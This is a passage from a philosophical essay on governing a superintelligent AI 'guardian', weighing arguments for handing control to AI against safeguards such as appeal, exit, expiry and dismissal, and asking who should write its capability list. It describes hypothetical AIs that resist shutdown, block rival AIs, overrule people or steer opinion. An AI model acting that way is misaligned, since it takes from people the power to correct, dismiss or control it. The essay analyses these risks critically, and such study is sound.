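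Sen replied in the same journal that year. He welcomed the concern but would not build it into the definition of a capability. His example is a disabled woman who cannot leave her house unaided. If nobody helps her, she stays in. If a social security scheme or kind volunteers always send helpers, she can go out whenever she wants. Her capability is the same if she instead has well-paid servants who must obey her. On Pettit's view, however, she is as unfree with the helpers as she was alone, because she depends on their goodwill. Sen thought an account of freedom needs both comparisons, since one based only on domination leaves out how much the helpers have done for her.

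That point counts in the guardian's favour, because Ruth, who walks home at night with its permission, is much better off than a woman who is afraid to walk home at all. But Sen's example treats the volunteers and the social security scheme as the same kind of help, even though only the scheme gives the person being helped a legal right to it. If an official withholds that help, she can take him to a court he does not control, but she has no such remedy if a volunteer stops coming. However reliable it is, a guardian that answers to nobody is like the volunteer, because Ruth could not challenge its decision to stop helping her.

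The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer doubts that unused power makes anyone less free. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), he imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than all his neighbours and could easily rule them, but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours have lost little or no freedom, because the giant is so unlikely to interfere. A well-designed guardian might seem even safer, since it has no moods and its designers have fixed its goals.

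But the giant leaves his neighbours alone, while the guardian acts on people every day and has to interpret its instructions each time. If most of what Ruth knows about the guardian comes from it or the company that built it, she also has no good way to estimate how likely it is to turn on her. Even if fixed goals made the guardian predictable, they would not satisfy Pettit, who asks whether the people under a power control it. A slave whose master had taken an unbreakable oath of kindness would be safer, but he still wouldn't control his master.

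### One woman's vote and a city's decision

The guardian could protect individual options, such as Ruth's freedom to sell her flat, for each person separately. It could protect every private choice this way and still decide everything the city has to decide together, such as how much surveillance to allow or what counts as a serious error. People would then run their own lives under rules they had no means of changing.

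The obvious protection against this is the political half of Nussbaum's tenth item, the right to take an effective part in the choices that govern one's life. Fairly read, the item includes the power to overrule the guardian. Suppose the city elects a council, and the guardian carries out the council's decisions about parks, schools and bus fares. Ruth can vote, speak at meetings and stand for office. A lenient auditor might mark the item as secured on those grounds, but the choice of whether the guardian may block a transfer governs Ruth's life far more than the choice of bus fare does.

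The power to dismiss the guardian is less clearly among the capabilities it must preserve. Voters in a democracy can remove a government but usually cannot abolish the constitutional court by a simple vote, and few people think this denies them an effective part in politics. A guardian could compare its own position to the court's.

The power to dismiss the guardian has to belong to the people of the city together. Nussbaum assigns capabilities to individuals first, but if any individual could dismiss the guardian alone, Owen would do it on Monday afternoon. A drafter therefore needs to write two clauses. The first gives each adult an equal part in the decision, which is an individual capability like the others. The second requires the decision to take effect even if the guardian disagrees, so that the guardian can't treat Ruth's vote as mere advice.

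Ruth's single vote has almost never decided anything, so someone might answer that she would lose nothing. The philosopher Adam Bales gives a reason to be careful about such claims in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), which asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it, and when the first would cause the second. A city that uses AI to run its trams has given AI some power and may have gained some itself. It is disempowered only if it can no longer change how the trams run.

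Losing the last word could be bad for people for two reasons. First, they use it to correct mistakes, though this matters less as the guardian improves and makes fewer of them. Second, they use it to make their society their own work, including the parts they are ashamed of. This second reason doesn't weaken as the guardian improves, but acting on it means accepting some worse results so that people can produce them themselves.

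### The argument for handover

Some people think the results matter more. The essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander separates handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first. They think well-aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

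He considers five arrangements, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The name Kemalist AI presumably alludes to the Turkish army, which removed governments several times in the name of Atatürk's principles and later let civilians rule again. Under the God arrangement, people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring this arrangement, and wonders how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

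Alexander also argues that government is a service that people could automate as they do other services. Mills reports similar reasoning from people around Anthropic. In this view, once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Likewise, once an AI can prevent disasters or stop people from harming themselves better than any person could, refusing to give it control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical.

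An essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought argues more ambitiously for handing off to AIs that reflect carefully on what is best and then do it, even if it differs greatly from what people do now. The main risk it raises is that AIs will lock in the moral beliefs of people alive in this century. This risk is serious, because people in every past century held some beliefs that now seem appalling. But handing off to AIs would also stop people from noticing such errors for themselves, and nobody could tell the AIs if their reflections went wrong.

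*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal, shows how little control humans could hand over to an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the political philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", a government that only protects people from violence, theft and similar wrongs. This watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would leave ordinary murders to the police, and would not intervene over Ruth's flat or even Owen's knife. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first tell Russia that it could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

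The watchman would still have the last word on several large questions. It would block or audit any AI that might rival it, and it would resist being shut down except through a procedure agreed in advance. Beyond keeping the peace, it would stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early and from using underhanded tactics in negotiations, such as threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a treaty. To police negotiations, it would have to judge which bargains are fair, and states disagree about that.

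### The objections and a disputed denial

Teslo objects that she cannot see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She reports that some people who build these systems do not want this outcome either but see no alternative. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, likewise told a Harvard audience that people in the industry agree on this future because they think it is inevitable rather than good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of AI safety people outside the companies hold some version of the handover view. She wrote this after three weeks in San Francisco, so the figure is an informed impression.

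Zhou (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that compete for control, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out. Any permanent settlement would leave permanent losers, who would be right to resist it. He concludes that nobody can trust one force with authority over everyone, and states that he does not consent. If he is right, Alexander's fifth arrangement has a problem beyond the difficulty of checking whether the AI is aligned, because there is no complete human will for it to be aligned with. His argument is weaker against the night watchman, which needs agreement only on a few things that nearly everyone wants to prevent.

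The dispute reached the heads of the companies in late November. Mills reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. An old Anthropic slide that emerged in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also reported that Amodei thought people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

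Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared handover to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently, and complained that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two rivals' public positions agree.

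The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, found the denial consistent with everything he knew Amodei to have said in public (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026). The closest he found to a contrary statement was the 2023 slide, which he doubts the company fully approved. Amodei's recorded remarks support delegating particular decisions, and none that Mills quotes supports building an AI that people could not overrule.

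His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful to a drafter, but he did not mention that it depends more on whether people can take the task back than on the task's size. Checking one payment is a task. If the guardian checks every payment in the city under a rule that nobody can change, it is governing, even though each check looks the same as before.

Mowshowitz thinks opponents of handover face a problem too, because as far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence either involves something worse or is "severely unstable". He discusses a plan from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people control their AIs through monitoring, and trustworthy AIs stay far enough ahead to contain the others. The plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee who observes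 that organisations that hand more of themselves over to AI tend to succeed. If the same is true of cities, a city that insists on making its own decisions may fall behind those that let AI decide.

That argument is about what will last. It does not make handover legitimate or show that people must hand over everything. Much of the pressure to do so comes from fear of conquest, which a watchman that prevented invasions would remove. A reader's comment under the night-watchman proposal suggests that an enforced peace would also reduce the pressure on states to compete economically. Giving up the last word on war might then help a city keep it on everything else. Mowshowitz's argument still leaves a drafter with a difficulty, because the city would need assurance that the watchman would not extend its duties, and only people who could dismiss it could provide that assurance.

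### Whether government is a service

Some government work is plainly a service, such as issuing passports or clearing snow, and nobody loses self-determination if an AI does it. Catching Owen's arm is similar, since almost everyone wants the same result. Alexander's argument works well where people agree on the result and care only how reliably they get it.

Much of politics is about deciding what the result should be. A plumber can fix a bath but does not decide whether the family should spend its money on a bath or a piano. When half the city wants more surveillance and half wants less, the guardian has no agreed goal to carry out. It could work out a fair compromise, perhaps a better one than the council would reach. But the losing half could not have changed the guardian's calculation by organising, arguing or winning the next election.

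People can also dismiss a plumber. States are harder to dismiss, and many have been far crueller than any guardian that its designers would choose to build. But David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always have more force than their governors. Even a tyrant therefore depends on opinion, if only that of his soldiers, and has to take some account of it. Governments have fallen because troops refused to fire. A guardian that runs on its own robots would have no troops who might refuse, so its good behaviour would depend on its goals alone.

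Supporters of a handover might reply that a large, fully informed majority could agree to it at the start. That would be better than no consent, and Zhou's refusal does not by itself give him a veto, since majorities in democracies often bind minorities. But a minority in a democracy has a reason to accept defeat because it may win a later vote. A permanent handover rules that out, which removes much of the minority's reason to accept the result.

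Irrevocable consent also binds people who never voted. The night-watchman proposal includes a useful example, though for another purpose. Suppose that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving the other powers all of Canada in return for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. The treaty would have no authority now, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving up. Both reasons apply at least as well to a generation that gives away the right to govern itself. The proposal is consistent with this because it lets the major powers amend or retire the watchman. Initial consent can therefore establish a guardian's authority, but people must be able to renew or withdraw that consent later.

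### Appeal, exit, expiry and dismissal

The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold described the trade-off between safety and human autonomy in *Living with Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Powerful AI has to be reliably aligned with human values to be safe, but they ask whether it will then police those values and reduce human autonomy. A guardian that always obeyed people would help them do terrible things, but if it refused every bad instruction, it would have the last word. A drafter should know how much safety each safeguard gives up to keep some authority in human hands.

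| Safeguard | What people can do with it | What happens if they use it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Reverse one decision | A court lets someone make a ruinous choice, or delays an urgent one |
| Exit | Live without the guardian's help | Those who leave suffer harms it would have prevented, and so may their children |
| Expiry date | End the guardian's authority by doing nothing | Protection lapses in the middle of a crisis |
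| Power of dismissal | End the guardian's authority at any time | A majority removes the protection of a minority it means to attack |

An appeal is the least risky of these, because a mistake affects only one case. Ruth would take the blocked transfer to a human court, which could order the guardian to release the money. The night-watchman proposal suggests leaving unclear rules to a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI assistants. It also suggests that the watchman might simulate a panel and follow what the simulated members agreed. Simulating the panel would be quick, but the guardian would then be judging its own case. The judges also need advice from people or systems that the guardian does not run, because otherwise they will hear only the guardian's side.

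The main danger of appeals is delay, and the rules for handling it should depend on the case. When the guardian wants to stop Ruth from risking her own money, she should be free to act until the court decides. But the guardian should keep holding Owen's arm during an appeal, though only for the few minutes that he is dangerous. Appeals also cannot change a bad rule that the guardian applies correctly. Ruth will lose every appeal if the law lets the guardian block foolish investments.

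People who can leave the guardian's care can refuse its help without persuading anyone else. Ruth could decline its forecasts, pauses and medical advice, and bear the losses. She could not opt out on Owen's behalf, so people who leave must still be barred from attacking those who stay. Children are the hard case, because parents who leave may also remove a child from the system that would have noticed her meningitis. Parents' current duties, such as finding a doctor for a sick child, would still have to apply after the family leaves.

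Even if each person has the right to leave a guardian, many people may be unable to leave at once. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to take the key and leave as long as the others do not, but the ten are not free to leave together. Similarly, if a few clinics and employers operate without the guardian, they may have room for the first thousand people who leave but not for half the city. The number of places outside the guardian's care should therefore grow with the number of people who want them.

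An expiry date protects people who have grown too passive to object. Goertzel's 200-year limit is too long, because everyone who had agreed to the guardian would probably be dead before it expired. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation may bind the next, and he calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A 19-year limit would give most adults a say in the guardian at least twice.

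The default matters as much as the length of the term. If the guardian's authority continues unless people vote to end it, a contented population will never vote. If it ends unless they renew it, they have to consider the question, but they may let it lapse through carelessness or a quarrel about something else. That mistake is more likely if the guardian succeeds, because after 19 quiet years few people will remember what it was preventing. Aggressors will also know the end date and can prepare for it. A drafter could reduce both risks by scheduling the renewal vote two years before the term ends and having the guardian give up its powers in stages.

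Of the four, only dismissal fully answers Pettit's objection, because slaves who can remove their master at any time are hardly under his control. It is also the most dangerous to misuse. The night-watchman proposal would require a consensus of the world's major powers to retire the watchman. Suppose, for illustration, that five bodies vote independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising a bad guardian and a 30 per cent chance of mistaking a good one for a bad one. If all five must agree, they will remove a bad guardian only 59 per cent of the time and a good one about 0.2 per cent of the time. If three votes are enough, they will remove a bad guardian 99 per cent of the time, but also a good one 16 per cent of the time.

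Real votes would be less reliable under either rule, because a superintelligence could influence all five bodies at once. Requiring consensus also lets any power that profits from the superintelligence keep it in place. Another comment under the proposal points out that the terms of a negotiated exit would depend on what happens if talks fail. At present the last resort is war, but the superintelligence would have abolished it, so powers that liked the existing arrangement could wait.

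A drafter can set different voting rules for different powers. A simple majority should be able to end the guardian's power to interfere in people's own mistakes, because if that vote is foolish, those harmed will mostly be adults who take risks with their own lives. Ending its protection against violence exposes people who may have voted to keep it. That decision should need a larger majority and two votes a year apart, so that a threatened minority has time to find other protection. A determined majority could still win both votes and then attack its neighbours. The only way to rule that out completely is to let the guardian decide which dismissals are legitimate, but people would then lose the power to dismiss it.

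The power is also useless to people who cannot judge when to use it. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. A city could ask for similar figures every year on how many decisions the guardian took over, how many of them a person could still make, and how often a court reversed the guardian's decisions.

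Practice would be more useful than figures. For a few days each year, the city could run its own police, hospitals and payments as a drill while the guardian stood aside. The city would run them less well than the guardian, and someone might be hurt whom the guardian would have saved. It could begin with payments, where people can usually correct mistakes, and leave the police until last.

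## Deciding who writes and amends the list

A city that can dismiss its guardian still needs a list of capabilities to judge the guardian by. Whoever writes the list needs authority over the people it will bind and enough knowledge to see what belongs on it. The writer must also be hard to influence improperly, because a company, a political faction or the guardian itself could gain from leaving something off.

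Suppose someone proposes that every adult must be able to risk her own property on her own judgement, the clause that would have protected Ruth on Thursday. Reasonable people could vote against it, since it would also let a lonely widower lose his house to a bad investment. Whether the clause is included depends a good deal on who writes the list.

### Philosophers

Nussbaum defends her list mainly by testing it against firmly held moral convictions. One example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that rape damages human dignity. She thinks the capability approach is the ethical theory that best fits such convictions. As further support, she appeals to a procedure in which people consult everyone a decision affects. To screen out adaptive preferences, she counts only "informed desires", which people form when others treat them with dignity.

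Nussbaum also hopes for what Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", in which people of different faiths accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic who believes property carries duties to the poor and a libertarian who believes it carries none could both accept Ruth's clause. But Nussbaum is unclear about whether this agreement already exists. In one place in *Women and Human Development* (2000), she seems to treat the list as already reflecting it, and in another she claims only that people could come to agree.

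The clause would conflict with the views of a community that holds its land in common and thinks no member should gamble with a share of it. Nussbaum would have to decide whether that community's view is a reason to change the list or a mistaken intuition. The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar objects to her having that power. She argues that the people who already accept the list keep the final authority to assess everyone else's moral views. They can dismiss any intuition that conflicts with the list as mistaken, and any such desire as uninformed. Nothing in the method makes them question themselves, and Jaggar thinks the result risks being illiberal and neo-colonialist.

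Jaggar would keep capabilities but make open discussion among the people affected their main justification. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a version of that proposal. Nussbaum's practice is also better than Jaggar suggests. She treated the list as fixed in the 1990s, but criticism later led her to accept that it could be revised.

Jaggar's objection is much stronger against a guardian that adopted Nussbaum's method. A philosopher who thinks Ruth's complaint is uninformed can only write an article explaining why, whereas a guardian could act on that opinion. Philosophers are also easy to capture. Only a few hundred people write about capability lists, so a guardian that wanted a clause removed could read all their work and prepare a separate argument for each of them.

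### The public

Sen would leave the choice to public reasoning, and he rejects a single complete and permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero for every purpose, in every society, permanently. He doesn't object to lists as such, and in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) he calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for specifying minimal rights.

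Sen gives three reasons why insisting on one fixed list would be dogmatic. First, people use lists for different purposes, and a list for measuring poverty need not match a list of human rights. Second, social conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made access to general communication an important capability for all Indians. Third, even when conditions stay the same, people can learn through argument what they had missed. Sen credits feminist economists with bringing out the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had barely recognised.

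All three reasons apply to a guardian. The older lists were written without experience of one, and people living under it may discover losses that nobody predicted. Ruth's clause addresses one such loss, since few people would think to claim a right to make bad investments until something had stopped them.

Sen tests such claims by asking whether they survive open and informed discussion. A government that has prevented its subjects from discussing a human right cannot refute that right by pointing out that none of them demand it. Likewise, a guardian could not cite a contented population as evidence against Ruth's clause if that population had never heard a good case for it.

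Sen also wants the discussion to include people from other societies. He quotes Adam Smith's advice to view our own sentiments "at a certain distance", as other people would, because a society that consults only itself may never notice its own prejudices. A guardian that covered the whole world would make this difficult, since every living critic would have grown up with it. The remaining outsiders would be people who had left its care and authors who died before it existed. That is another reason to keep records that the guardian does not control.

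People can make some decisions together without agreeing about everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Sen's point with four groups who think literacy matters a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth as much as health. Even if they never settle on a number, all four would prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to the reverse, and a government can act on that shared preference.

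The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sen has never explained in detail how a public should select its capabilities. The economist and philosopher Ingrid Robeyns points out that public choices can be arbitrary too, because some participants have more influence than others and some know much less. If 60 per cent of the city likes having bad investments blocked, a majority vote will leave out Ruth's clause no matter how well she argues for it.

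### What a vote already assumes

Claassen, whose own list starts from navigational agency, argues in *Making Capability Lists* (2011) that not everything can be left to a vote. A fair vote requires participants to be equals in certain respects, with each able to get information, reason about it and speak without fear of being attacked. A capability theorist would naturally describe these as capabilities, so someone other than the voters must choose a few capabilities before the first vote. A theorist who refuses to choose any has no way to tell whether a vote is fair.

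Claassen also denies that philosophers who write lists bypass democracy. A philosopher can offer a list as one citizen among others, and it takes effect only if the public adopts it. Plato's philosopher-kings, by contrast, rule because they know the truth. Claassen adds that, ironically, philosophers who base their lists on actual public debates may attract more political criticism than those who work by reasoning alone, presumably because they seem to be speaking for the public.

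The philosopher Morten Byskov replied in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) that this overestimates how much philosophical theory the process needs. He wants philosophers to look for ways to strengthen democratic procedures. He later counted at least fourteen methods that theorists have proposed or used for selecting capabilities. Many of these methods combine philosophical principles with public deliberation. In the one he prefers, theorists draft a list, the public criticises it and produces its own, and the two sides compare the lists and repeat the process. He admits that some conflicts may never be resolved.

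Claassen's argument succeeds, but it supports only a short list. Fair voting requires safety, education, free speech, free association and access to information, but not obviously play or contact with other species. The argument partly supports Ruth's clause, because people who depend on someone else for their livelihood may be afraid to vote against him. British landlords used to evict tenants who voted against their wishes, and Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 partly for that reason. A guardian that approves every payment Ruth makes has more power over her than those landlords had over their tenants, and it might also know how she voted.

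### Robeyns's criteria and the British list

Robeyns proposed rules for drawing up lists of capabilities in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003). Whoever writes a list should state every item explicitly, so that others can dispute it, and should explain and defend the method that produced it. They should choose a level of abstraction that suits the list's purpose. If the list will guide policy, they should first write an ideal version and then a practical one that allows for missing data and limited resources. They should include everything important and no item that another item already covers.

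The rule about two versions is the most useful for a guardian. Engineers may find that they can measure whether Ruth is healthy but not whether she directs her own life, and may drop the second item for now. If they keep only the practical version, their successors will not know that anything is missing. Keeping both versions on record lets anyone ask each year whether the engineers can measure the dropped item yet.

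The rules do not specify who should write the list, however. A company could follow all five, and so could the guardian. Even in a public process, the outcome depends a good deal on who runs the meetings. When Alkire used Finnis's goods as prompts in Pakistan, a facilitator helped each group to deliberate, and the participants turned out to value religion and social life as well as income. A facilitator with an interest in the answer could have steered the groups to a different one, and a guardian would be an extremely skilful facilitator.

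Britain has tried a mixed procedure on a national scale. Polly Vizard and Tania Burchardt of the London School of Economics developed a capability list for the Equalities Review, a government-commissioned inquiry in 2006 and 2007 that needed a way to measure inequality. They first derived a core list from international human rights treaties, then consulted members of the general public and people from groups at high risk of discrimination or disadvantage. Participants could expand and refine the list but could not remove the minimum set by the treaties, so the consultation changed the list's detail and emphasis more than its foundations. The final list covered ten areas of life, including physical security, legal security, and "participation, influence and voice". The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which opened in 2007, adopted the framework for its reports on the state of the country.

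The treaties gave the list an authority that no philosopher has, because governments negotiated and ratified them. They also protected unpopular minorities from the consultation. But governments leave things out when they cannot agree, as they did with property. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to own property, but the two main treaties that followed in 1966 contain no general right to it. A drafter who started from those two treaties would not find Ruth's clause or anything close to it, so the public would have to add it.

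In 2017 the commission replaced the ten areas with six, and "identity, expression and self-respect" no longer had its own heading. A body that publishes statistics can reasonably reorganise its categories. But if the same list had limited what a guardian could do, merging two headings could have removed a protection without anyone voting to remove it.

### Constitutions written by companies

AI companies already write documents of this kind for the systems they sell. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The philosopher Amanda Askell led the writing, other Anthropic staff contributed, and the company sought comments from outside experts and Claude models.

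Ruth would like much of what Anthropic tells Claude. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally put their autonomy ahead of its concern for their welfare. It should also help people reason for themselves and avoid encouraging forms of dependence they would not endorse on reflection. Claude is absolutely prohibited from helping anyone disempower most of humanity or seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic also says that giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody could take back would be a further step that calls for extreme caution.

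OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which its staff first published in 2024 and have revised repeatedly. OpenAI instructs its models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's goals, and then to respect the user's decision. The models must not pursue their own agenda by steering people. OpenAI also commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used, and rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

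Both companies wrote these rules for assistants that customers can leave for a competitor's, and both can change the rules without asking anyone else. Any drafter would need their help, because they know far more than any philosopher or voter about how a written principle affects a model's behaviour. Their authority to decide what goes on the list is much weaker, because people could not switch guardians if there were only one. A company that earned money from each decision its guardian took over would also have a reason to keep Ruth's clause out of the list.

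The companies have sometimes asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution that shared roughly half its content with the one its staff had written. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the staff version, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

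The method selected statements that appealed to participants across different opinion groups. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out whatever divides people. A city that used it to limit a guardian would probably get clauses about honesty and fairness, but none about whether Ruth may gamble with her flat.

The experiment had a small effect on later products. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but Anthropic staff wrote the 2026 constitution. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked roughly a thousand people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they differed. These were consultations, because in each case the company chose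 the questions and decided which answers to adopt. The British participants, by contrast, worked under treaties that neither they nor the organisers could overrule.

### What people would want if they knew more

Every candidate considered so far for writing the list knows less than the superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He also wanted those wishes to be able to block an action more easily than authorise one.

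Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A follows his decision but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence could correct for humanity's moral errors as the helper could correct for Fred's factual one. The programmers would not have to write their own values into it, and people would have less reason to fight over who the programmers were. A list of capabilities written in any past century would have left out many people, and Yudkowsky's proposal is a serious attempt to avoid repeating that mistake.

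Fred can open both boxes afterwards and see that his helper was right, but no one can check in the same way a guardian's claim that a wiser Ruth would not want her clause. The only evidence is the guardian's own model of that wiser Ruth, who does not exist. If the actual Ruth disagrees, the guardian can put that down to her not yet being wise. An honest guardian could make this mistake as easily as a dishonest one. Jaggar's complaint applies here too, but the theorist is now far more powerful and is also the one the list is supposed to restrain.

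Yudkowsky considered a safeguard he called the Last Judge, a person who could look at the predicted outcome and veto it but not change it. That would be better than no safeguard, but the judge decides only once, before the system takes over, and must understand a future that the rest of humanity cannot.

Sen's theory contains a similar danger. He defines capabilities as freedoms to live in ways that people "have reason to value", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three interpretations of that phrase. It could mean what people have actually reasoned their way to valuing, what they would value after proper reflection, or what is valuable regardless of what they think. A guardian could cite Sen under the second or third interpretation to justify overruling the public. A drafter who uses the phrase should state that only reasoning by actual people counts.

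Even if the guardian predicted perfectly and wrote exactly the list that a city's people would have written, it would violate their freedom by writing it for them. Sen gives an example of this kind of violation. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening, but before she leaves, the authorities order her to go out. She does what she had already chosen to do, but the authorities have violated her freedom because she now does it under orders.

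The guardian's predictions can still be useful. It could publish the list it expects people to reach after another century of argument, explain its reasons, and let people debate it. Earlier generations would have benefited from a forecast that their descendants would condemn slavery, but they would also have needed the freedom to reject a forecast that their descendants would approve of it.

### Amending the list under a guardian

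Nussbaum (2014) compares the demands of her list to those of a well-written national constitution, and countries have some experience in deciding how constitutions can be amended. The German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity, because its drafters had seen a dictator dismantle the previous constitution by largely legal means. The American constitution of 1787 also barred amendments to a clause protecting the slave trade, though only until 1808. People who write a permanent clause can't always tell whether they are protecting later generations from a tyrant or imposing their own worst beliefs on them.

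Claassen's argument suggests that the clauses that deserve the most protection are those people need in order to change the others: free speech and association, education, physical safety, a secret vote, and sources of information outside the guardian's control. If one generation removes these, the next cannot restore them. A mistake about play or other species is easier to correct because people can still campaign against it.

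The guardian must also have no part in amending the list, including by interpretation. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled that parliament could not alter the "basic structure" of the constitution, a limit the text does not mention. Many Indians are glad of the ruling, but it gave judges the final word on which amendments are valid. If a guardian ruled that "property" no longer included the power to sell, it would be amending the list without anyone's consent.

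A slow change in people's opinions is harder to guard against. Suppose that 30 per cent of the city would abolish Ruth's clause today, and that living under a helpful guardian raises the figure by one percentage point a year. After 21 years, a majority would want to abolish it. Requiring two votes, held a year apart, would protect the city from a moment of panic, but here the second vote would only confirm the first by a slightly larger margin. The guardian may have given people such good advice that taking a risk without it came to seem eccentric, and it need not have campaigned or lied to change their opinions.

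The city cannot treat every such change as manipulation, because people also change their minds for good reasons. In 1983 about two-thirds of Irish voters voted to add a ban on abortion to their constitution, and in 2018 about two-thirds voted to remove it. Whichever result one prefers, a rule making the first permanent would have prevented the second.

A city can look for the guardian's influence by comparing people who have had more and less of it. If 70 per cent of those who consult the guardian daily would drop Ruth's clause, but only 35 per cent of those who live without it, the city has a reason to wait. This comparison is imperfect because people who left the guardian's care probably already valued their independence more. A better method is to choose people at random. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 citizens, selected to represent the population, spent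 several weekends hearing evidence on the subject. A city could ask a similar assembly to live without the guardian's advice for some months before considering an amendment. That would not undo a lifetime's influence, but the members would at least have some experience of making their own decisions before judging whether other people need it.

The assembly should also read the original arguments for and against each clause, in copies that the guardian has never been able to alter. The guardian may answer the assembly's factual questions in public, where human experts can challenge the answers.

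The size of the majority needed to amend the list should depend on what the amendment would let the guardian do. Making clauses easy to add and hard to delete is not enough, because a new clause can take freedom away even if it sounds generous. Adding "being protected from financial ruin", for example, would give the guardian a duty to block Ruth's transfer. Any amendment that allows the guardian to do more to people against their will should therefore need a large majority, whether it adds words or deletes them, and a simple majority should be enough to reverse it.

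## Setting minimum levels and settling conflicts

Even if the city adopts its list with Ruth's clause on it, the list doesn't specify how much of each capability the guardian owes her. Nobody has perfect safety or complete freedom of movement, and a guardian could take away much of either before people agreed that the capability was gone. The drafter has to set a minimum level for each capability and decide what the guardian should do when it cannot meet all of them at once.

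### An ample minimum

Nussbaum wants every citizen to be above an "ample" threshold on all ten of her capabilities. She thinks justice requires at least this much, and she takes no position on inequalities above the threshold. For some capabilities, though, the threshold is an equal share. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much influence their votes carried. She thinks religious freedom must also be equal, and suspects that schooling must be equal or close to it, while housing only has to be decent and ample. A guardian that gave extra votes to the people whose judgement it trusted would therefore put everyone else below the political threshold, even if they each kept one vote.

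Nussbaum leaves each nation to set the exact levels and the details of the items, but asks that the levels be "aspirational but not utopian". If a level is too low, a country can meet it without giving people what their dignity requires. If it is too high, no country can meet it, and conflicts between items appear everywhere. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* examines her claim that every nation currently falls short.

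If the safety threshold required preventing every assault, a government would fail to meet it, but a guardian might succeed by watching every room. The drafter should therefore set the threshold at a level the guardian can reach by means that the other nine items on the list permit.

### Tragic choices

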